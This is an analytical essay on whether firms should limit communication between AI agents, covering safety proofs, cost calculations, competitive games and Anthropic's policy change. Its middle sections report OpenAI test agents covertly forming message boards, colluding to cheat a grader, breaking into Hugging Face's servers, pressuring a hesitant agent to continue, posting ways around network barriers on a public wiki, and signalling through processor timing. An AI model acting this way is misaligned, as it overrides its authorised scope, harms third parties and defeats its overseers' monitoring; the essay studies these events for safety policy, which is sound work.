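Franco and Gershenson prove that safe agents can be unsafe together. Their smallest example has two agents. One only sends a number. The other takes a dangerous action if it receives one particular number, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, because the sender never takes the dangerous action and the receiver never gets a number. Together they are dangerous if and only if the sender sends that number.

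A firm cannot solve this problem with a list of approved agents. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that allows every safe pair must include all four agents. But that list also allows the dangerous pair, sender 1 and receiver 1.

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) reaches the same conclusion by examining what agents can do. Two abilities may be harmless separately but give access to a forbidden third when combined. For instance, if one agent can read confidential files and another can send email outside the firm, together they can leak the files. Spera found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tool-use tasks had a step that needed several abilities at once. These were ordinary dependencies, not dangerous ones, so the figure shows only that tasks often require combined abilities. Spera works for a company, says a provisional patent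 covers the method, and had not finished repeating the count on two further datasets.

In Spera's model, taking abilities away from a safe group of agents can never make it unsafe. This is compatible with Zhu's required-route tasks, where withholding a message caused violations, because Spera's model covers what agents could do and Zhu measured what they chose to do. Zhu's executor could always break the rule, and the message gave it a way to comply.

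Both proofs show that dangerous combinations exist, but not how often a firm would encounter one. They still affect how a firm should monitor its agents. Franco and Gershenson show that agents can split a dangerous computation so that each agent's own monitor sees only a harmless part. A monitor that covers every agent would see all the parts, but this may not be possible when the agents belong to different companies.

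### Which messages are worth blocking

Zhu's results make it possible to estimate R for the optional tasks. Let q be the share of tasks in which the required condition is not met, d the drop in violations in those tasks, and L what a violation costs the firm. Then

R = q × d × L.

Suppose the condition is unmet in 10 per cent of tasks (q = 0.1), a properly completed task is worth $10, and token costs stay the same. Withholding every message from the team of four lowers completion by 40.6 points in benign tasks and safe completion by about 20 points in risky ones. The firm loses 0.9 × $4.06 + 0.1 × $2.02 = $3.86 per task. The expected saving from fewer violations, R, is 0.1 × 0.203 × L, where L is the cost of a violation, so the limit pays only if a violation costs at least $190. If the condition is unmet in 1 per cent of tasks, that minimum rises to about $1,990.

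The table shows the same calculation, with q at 10 per cent, for narrower measures. Zhu tested the two instructions on a subset of 192 messages. The last row is a calculation from the follow-up, which assumes that a filter recognises every recommendation to act directly.

| Measure | Completion lost, benign version (points) | Violations avoided, risky version (points) | Pays if a violation costs at least |
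|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold every message | 40.6 | 20.3 | $190 |
| Replace every message with a neutral one | 26.5 | 16.5 | $151 |
| Tell the executor to treat advice only as evidence | 17.7 | 9.4 | $178 |
| Tell the executor to check conditions first | 8.9 | 8.9 | $90 |
| Replace only advice to act directly | at most 20.6 | 20.5 | at most $91 |

The rows come from separate runs, so small differences mean little, but the comparison between the second and last rows uses the same 959 cases. Replacing every message would have left 60 violations, while replacing only the advice to act directly would have left 21, because the executor would still have received the advice to check first. The narrower measure is also less costly in these tasks.

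A firm therefore has most reason to block messages that urge or authorise an action, and least reason to block those that explain where to find a missing fact. Similarly, Jing and colleagues count a message as a breach of isolation only if it exceeds the trust or authority its sender should have. Anthropic's rule that a message between Claude Code sessions cannot approve a permission request follows the same principle.

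Filtering by content has a serious weakness, though. In Franco and Gershenson's example, the dangerous message is just a number, and a filter can't identify it as suspicious without information about what the receiver will do. An attacker can also disguise an instruction as information. For agents whose permissions are dangerous in combination, such as the file reader and the email sender, cutting the link between them is safer than trying to recognise the bad message, and the rest of the team can still talk.

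The best argument for a blanket limit is that it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the danger. But it is the harder rule to defend inside a firm, because people see the unfinished work it causes every day, while the violations it prevents are invisible and may be rare. Engineers can point to tasks where a message would have prevented a violation, and upgrading to a model that gives better advice may remove most of the limit's benefit. Engineers can also propose replacing the team with one agent. Zhu's single agent, which made four passes over the combined information, completed 93.2 per cent of the benign tasks, against 55.9 per cent for the team without the message. It broke rules about as rarely as that team did.

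## OpenAI's isolated agents that found a way to communicate

In Zhu's experiment, a broken rule harmed nobody. In a real accident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a security test found a way to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The accident shows what kinds of losses belong in R, although OpenAI has described its own losses without giving a monetary value.

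### How the agents came to share a message board

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw that it must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some of them for days. It switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment without direct internet access. But the sandboxes fetched ready-made software from a shared internal store.

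Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents with unsolvable tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in the store. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

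One shared service was enough to connect all the agents. A message board for 1,200 agents needs only 1,200 links, one per agent, while direct messaging between every pair would need 719,400.

The unsolvable tasks seem to have driven much of this. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI states that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in, but they believed an automated grader would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that grader.

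The agents used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories. Many recognised that this was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. In Zhu's experiment, too, nearly all the risk came from messages that urged an agent to act. Some agents on OpenAI's message board refused to take part.

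### A limit that nobody decided to drop

OpenAI still meant agents in most of its training and testing to be isolated from one another, and allowed messages only in tasks where it had switched on a collaboration tool. It controlled network access partly to prevent unauthorised connections. Isolation probably also made the tests more informative, because answers that agents share reveal little about what one model can do.

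The agents got software packages from a shared internal store, which was more reliable than public sources and reduced their contact with the internet. But Wijk and colleagues explain that the store's software was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and an agent with the minimal permissions for installing packages could also post messages. The agents therefore needed no special access to start the board, although they later exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet.

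OpenAI also had warnings. According to its technical report, an agent wrote the first note to other agents on 12 May, during training, asking for a missing file. Later that month, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board, and decided the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

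On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the store and removed a password that many agents had shared. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect, because the leaders handling the response didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.

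Claude Code's customers could lose a limit on agent communication through a software update, whereas OpenAI's agents themselves turned a service meant for another purpose into a communication channel.

OpenAI trains its models to communicate through the collaboration tool because this lets them work faster, but the training may have made the limit harder to enforce. OpenAI believes that the models generalised from it and began to look for other agents even without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became more frequent as training went on. If OpenAI is right, a firm that profits from communication between agents in one product will have to spend more to keep agents apart elsewhere.

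### What the agents gained by communicating

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The group built solvable versions of many of the programs agents were supposed to attack. It also gathered information about the grader from agents that had already submitted their answers.

Part of the advantage came from agents that risked failing their own task to learn something for the others. An agent with little computing budget left might try to crash its target program to see what happened. An agent working alone would have no reason to do this, because it could not use the result afterwards.

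The agents also organised themselves. One with an unusually large budget sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. But agents also duplicated work and got in each other's way.

This is good evidence that communication expanded what the agents could do, but it doesn't show by how much, because nobody ran the same agents without the board. The investigators also left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

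None of this was useful to OpenAI. The agents' scores didn't improve, because the real grader checked only the flag, and the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the one they had. A higher score wouldn't have helped OpenAI either, since a task solved by cheating doesn't show how good the model is at breaking into software. In the decision rule, opening the channel might have raised the agents' success rate, but v, the value of each success to the firm, was zero or negative.

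OpenAI had good reason to keep these agents apart but failed to do so, which means the incident doesn't show a firm giving up safety to gain capability. But the methods that helped the agents cheat, such as dividing the work and sharing discoveries, would also be useful for work that customers pay for. The incident therefore suggests that limiting communication is valuable in security tests but could make a product less useful.

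### A second message board on a public wiki

OpenAI's agents had apparently found another place to communicate in the weeks before the July attack. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on a small German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous ten years.

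The agents had to look up facts on the web to answer a series of questions, some within about a minute. They were supposed to read the internet but not write to it, but they found a way to post on the wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. On 20 June, for example, one agent posted a technique for getting past a network barrier, and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked.

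Von Arx and colleagues say these agents were probably a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Von Arx's team could read only the agents' posts, not their private reasoning, so it knew less about their motives than the METR and Redwood investigators did.

They also believe that OpenAI knew about the wiki. Visits to it from internet addresses linked to OpenAI began on 21 June, and the agents almost stopped posting the next day. This evidence is circumstantial, since the agents' task might simply have ended. OpenAI's August reports do not explicitly mention the wiki, and Von Arx and colleagues criticise the company for saying nothing publicly. In October, OpenAI said that it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The newspaper does not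 name the organisations, so the statement does not answer the specific claims about the wiki.

The wiki case suggests that the problem went beyond one badly chosen internal service, because closing that service would not have stopped agents that could post on a public website. The case also shows how a firm that hears of only some of the accidents its agents cause will underestimate R. The wiki's moderators had to delete the posts, and outsiders made the case public more than two months after the posting had largely stopped.

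### What the failure cost OpenAI

Several setbacks followed within three months, but the July attack did not cause all of them:

- **The research model.** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack by 25 July, along with models derived from it. The attack caused this directly.
- **The August pause.** OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause to the escape. The attack was one cause, but OpenAI also gave the hacking ability of its forthcoming model, Astra, as a separate reason for stronger safeguards.
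- **The September pause.** On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. The new escape was the direct cause, though the July attack may have made OpenAI readier to stop.
- **GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. The test results were the stated reason, not the July attack.
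- **The Senate inquiry.** Senator Josh Hawley opened it in September specifically over the breach, according to Axios.
- **The FTC inquiry.** The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating several AI developers. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the attack cannot have been the original cause.

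The attack therefore clearly accounts for the Senate inquiry and the loss of the research model, and partly for the August pause. Counting all six would exaggerate the damage from this one failure. But the list also leaves out smaller costs, such as the roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits that the outside investigators used, which OpenAI provided for free.

Hugging Face bore other costs, since it had to detect the intrusion, replace stolen credentials and lock the agents out. Unless it can recover these costs from OpenAI, they are external harm and don't enter OpenAI's R. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its own customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

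### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August reports and an October statement describe changes to the whole research environment, not just to the store.

| Area | Before the attack | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate sandboxes, with rules that varied by task | Virtual machines for high-risk code, two independent network barriers, and messages only between authorised agents |
| Shared services | One software store for many agents | Store removed from the sandboxes; remaining services isolated, restricted or replaced |
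| Internet | Live access for some tasks | No live access in frontier training; a stored copy of web pages instead |
| Monitoring | No monitoring of agents' written reasoning in these tests | Monitoring required in training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Response | Staff could let a suspicious run continue | For the most severe alerts, staff must pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

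Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs. The new system also checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it had improved those monitors after studying this incident, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar one.

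This kind of monitoring gives OpenAI a reason to keep its agents' communication readable. If agents exchanged hidden vectors, monitors that read written reasoning could miss much of what the agents communicated, though checks of internal activity might still catch some of it.

The changes brought what OpenAI called "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and some work could not restart in August until engineers had upgraded its safeguards. In another August post, OpenAI said it had also paused some use of its frontier models in research right after the attack. The new monitors and test attacks need computing power that OpenAI could otherwise use for research. OpenAI has not said how much any of this cost, so nobody outside the company can compare the cost with R.

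Even these changes did not fully isolate the agents. OpenAI had teams of agents attack the new defences during the September pause. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that the agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way to signal to each other through the timing of a shared processor. OpenAI fixed several weaknesses and added checks for attempts to collaborate. Closing every such channel might require separate hardware for each agent, which would cost far more than a separate software store.

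OpenAI also made these test attacks part of its safety cases, the arguments and evidence it uses to decide whether training can go ahead securely. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has reserved substantial computing power to continue them. This addresses the main weakness of the old arrangement, in which OpenAI relied on a barrier after agents had found a way through it.

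OpenAI still decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. In October, METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### How long one accident keeps R high

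OpenAI reacted differently to two accidents that it discovered in the same month. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over the software store, and it resumed testing within two days. After the attack on Hugging Face, it rebuilt much of its research environment. The first accident had already shown that agents could communicate and break through barriers, but the leaders in charge did not understand this. The second also harmed another company and became public. A firm's estimate of R may therefore depend as much on who gets hurt and who finds out as on what it learns about the agents.

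A firm that weighed the evidence consistently would stay cautious for years. Suppose it expects such an accident once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and gives this belief the weight of five years of experience, equivalent to half an accident in five years. If an accident happens the following year, the estimate rises to 1.5 / 6 = 0.25 a year. The estimate would return to 1.5 / 15 = 0.1 only after nine more years without an accident.

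But R for isolation can fall much sooner if the firm adds other safeguards. In an invented example, an accident costs the firm $100 million and isolation prevents half of all accidents. After an accident, the firm raises its estimate of the yearly chance of one from 10 to 25 per cent, so the yearly saving from isolation rises from $5 million to $12.5 million. If the firm then adds monitoring that stops 90 per cent of accidents before they do damage, isolation saves only $1.25 million a year, less than before the accident, even though the firm now thinks agents are more likely to cause one. If monitoring stops only half, isolation saves $6.25 million. A firm that trusts its monitors might therefore relax its isolation.

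OpenAI plans to train without live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what evidence would be enough. The October findings by METR and Redwood are a reason not to rely on monitoring in place of isolation, because isolation is more valuable when an agent can hide its actions.

Whether a firm keeps a restriction also depends on its type. A firm loses training time every day that a pause lasts, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The stored copy of the web took work to build but should be cheaper to maintain, and OpenAI says that training and most tests don't need the live internet. OpenAI could therefore keep this barrier even after its estimate of R had fallen. A stricter separation would be harder to sustain. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that physically disconnecting data centres would require research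 teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*).

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed sandboxed research environments among the company's safeguards. This suggests that the general policy lasted at least four months, though some restrictions may have been lifted by December. We can't tell from those four months how long a single accident keeps R high, because the September escape and reports of other incidents gave OpenAI new reasons for caution. A better test would be a long period without accidents in which a competitor gained from giving its agents more freedom.

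## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and the pressure of competition

OpenAI tightened its safeguards after accidents, but competition can lead a firm to loosen them. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training new models if its safety measures fell behind, and gave its competitors' behaviour as a main reason. Unlike Cursor's separation of its workers, the promise was a declared safety rule, so it is a more direct test of whether firms keep such rules voluntarily, although it did not concern messages between agents.

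### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the policy required Anthropic to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities arrive before the safeguards.

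The promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge therefore depended on competitors' actions well before 2026, but the exception was in a footnote and many readers thought the pledge was binding.

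### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The safeguards that Anthropic had already built, ASL-3, are in the first group. Protection against theft of a model by a state is now only a recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

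| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, while Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
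| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay |

For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, though that is when a firm is under the most pressure to cut corners.

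Anthropic mainly argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act, and that the US government had moved slowly on safety. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition".

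Cost explains which commitments Anthropic kept. It reported that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, but that safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company. As the decision rule would predict, it kept the cheap safeguards and gave up its commitment to the expensive ones. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead, had not yet arisen, so it withdrew its promise to pause because of losses it expected rather than losses it had already suffered.

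### Criticism and defence

The blogger Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, since 11 of them had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its first version. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own new safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports.

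On balance, though, Williams and Freund defend the change. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge, paused when necessary and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down the risk of its own models. Or it could have dropped the pledge and explained why, which they prefer. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

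If informed observers did not expect Anthropic to keep the promise once doing so hurt the company, competitors probably didn't either, and so had little reason to slow down in return. Anthropic can change the policy without anyone else's consent. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up. Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May. But the company must publish each change, which is why the public could debate its decision to drop the pledge.

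### The September pledges on outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger assessment by independent evaluators working inside the company. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this by giving evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had started to receive such access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could publish without prior approval, and Anthropic could redact only limited categories such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR was the only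 evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under stricter terms. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which important findings depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, so competition can weaken public auditing even when a firm gives auditors access.

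OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assesses its monitoring.
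- **Transluce** reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.
- **Goodfire** analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These evaluators have less freedom than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the agents' posts on the German wiki, said that no evaluator could read the company's internal chat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source, but OpenAI itself acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote.

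Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

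Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's programme is valuable but does not meet Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. By the end of November, Anthropic had largely carried out its commitment with one evaluator, while OpenAI had begun a more restricted version of what it had promised.

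### A game between two firms

A simple game shows why a firm might drop a limit that it would prefer everyone to keep. Firms A and B sell competing agents, and each decides whether to keep a communication limit. The table gives their hypothetical annual profits in millions of dollars, with A's profit listed first.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
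| **A drops the limit** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps the limit, A earns 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops the limit, A earns 8 by dropping it too and 6 by keeping it. Each firm therefore earns more by dropping the limit, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms drop the limit and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both kept it.

**A penalty can change the outcome.** Suppose a firm that drops the limit expects to lose F through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If its rival keeps the limit, the firm gets 13 − F by dropping it and 10 by keeping it, so it does better to keep it when F is above 3. If its rival has dropped the limit, the firm gets 8 − F by dropping it too and 6 by keeping it, so it does better to keep it when F is above 2. Both firms therefore keep the limit when F is above 3. If F is 2.5, a firm would drop the limit if its rival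 kept it (10.5 against 10) but keep it if its rival dropped it (6 against 5.5), so one firm may end up keeping the limit alone.

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If only one violation in ten is discovered, the penalty must be more than 30 for the expected penalty to be above 3.

**No penalty is needed if dropping the limit alone pays only 9.** The limit might save enough tokens, for instance, that a firm gains little from its rival's restraint. If B keeps the limit, A now prefers 10 to 9 and keeps it as well. But if B drops it, A still prefers 8 to 6. The firms can therefore settle on either outcome, depending on what each expects of the other. If q is the probability that B keeps the limit, A should keep it when

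10q + 6(1 − q) > 9q + 8(1 − q), or q > 2/3.

A firm that is less than two-thirds sure its rival will keep the limit will drop its own, even though it wants both to keep it. Information about the rival is valuable in this version, but it would not help by itself in the original version, because there the firm does better by dropping the limit whatever its rival does.

A credible conditional promise can help in both versions. If A keeps the limit only as long as B does, and can react at once, B must choose between 10 with the limit and 8 without it, so B keeps the limit. Anthropic's second commitment, to delay if every competitor has strong safeguards, resembles such a promise. But Anthropic also requires strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, so a single secretive company could prevent the condition from being met.

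### Models of a race to powerful AI

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a similar conflict in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures how much it minds losing.

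Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the follower s(1 − e). The leader can therefore stay ahead only if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e is only 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. In this model the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. This fits the first of Anthropic's two promises to delay, which applies while it has a significant lead. Armstrong and colleagues also found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. The last finding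 is about capabilities, so it isn't evidence against letting rivals see each other's safeguards.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago, with Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University, developed a newer model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. The model assumes that firms believe being first is enormously valuable, and that unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including firms that did not build it (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Each firm must divide its resources between speed and safety.

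In the model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter, so AGI arrives sooner and the probability of harm rises. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a firm that withdraws would still suffer from a catastrophe. However, if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. More computing power can also improve safety when there are few firms, because they then have enough for both speed and precautions.

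Both models depend on a very large prize for coming first. That may fairly describe the race to build the most capable AI systems, but it fits the market for coding agents less well. A coding company that loses a customer this month can win it back with a better product next month, so the company risks less by keeping a limit for a while. The models are more relevant to agents that help a developer build its next AI system, where a few months' advantage could matter much more.

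### When competition rewards safety

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Will Rinehart (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute argues that competition has made models safer. He cites results from Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour in realistic conversations, which a second model then scores. Over 2025, misalignment scores fell substantially for Anthropic's models, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress, even as capabilities rose. Rinehart treats xAI as an exception and warns that the trend may not continue with much more capable models.

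The scores are good evidence that companies can improve safety while competing hard, but they don't show that competition caused the improvement. Anthropic also used its auditor's scores as a target when improving its models, so the scores may have improved more than behaviour outside the tests. Rinehart's argument is most convincing for faults that customers notice, such as a model deceiving them. Customers seldom see the messages that agents exchange, so they would have less reason to pay for a limit on those messages.

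The game can include customers who value safety. If they pay more for agents with a communication limit, a firm's payoff from dropping the limit may fall from 13 to 9 or lower, even without a law. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined such changes in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each factor corresponds to a part of the game, and the last column shows how it applies to communication limits.

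| Factor | In the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each firm is more confident that the other will keep the limit | An evaluator confirms both firms' settings |
| Shared upside | The 10 rises | Fewer accidents make customers more willing to use agents |
| Low exposure | The 6 rises | The limit barely affects performance, so a firm that keeps it alone loses few customers |
| Low advantage | The 13 falls | Large customers refuse to buy agents without the limit |
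| Shared downside | The 8 falls | Accidents lead customers to avoid every firm's agents |

### How a communication limit differs from a pause

A firm usually gives up much less by limiting its agents' messages than by pausing development, which delays the whole next model. Kim and colleagues' hub-only teams, for example, did nearly as well as all-to-all teams on most tasks. Many communication limits therefore probably fit the version of the game where a firm that drops the limit alone gets a payoff of 9, and firms could keep them without the help that a pause would need.

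But a communication limit is much easier to drop unnoticed than a pause. Customers and competitors may eventually work out that a developer has stopped releasing models, but they can't see when an engineer, or a software update like those to Claude Code, lets worker agents message each other. The low chance of discovery reduces the expected penalty for dropping the limit and slows retaliation by rivals.

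To see the effect of slow retaliation, suppose the two firms play the original game every quarter, and each will drop the limit for good once it learns that the other has done so. A firm that secretly drops it earns 13 instead of 10 until the rival finds out, and 8 instead of 10 from then on. If the firm values next quarter's profit at d times this quarter's, and discovery takes k quarters, keeping the limit pays at least as well when

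3(1 − dᵏ) ≤ 2dᵏ, or dᵏ ≥ 0.6.

If the rival finds out after one quarter, d must be at least 0.6, and if it finds out after four, d must be at least 0.88. A firm that is short of money or expects to sell the business soon may not be that patient.

A firm can also keep the limit for some tasks and drop it for others. Suppose the whole gain from dropping it comes from the hardest fifth of tasks, such as long software projects. The firm could remove the limit for those tasks, earn the full 13 and still advertise that it restricts communication on 80 per cent of its tasks. If agents on the hardest tasks also have the widest access to the firm's systems, most of the safety benefit could disappear. A useful commitment would therefore have to list the tasks it covers and record every exception.

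Selective limits can also help safety. OpenAI, for example, could isolate agents in security tests while letting them message each other in its products. A firm is more likely to keep a narrow rule for high-risk work than a general rule that engineers want to get around every day.

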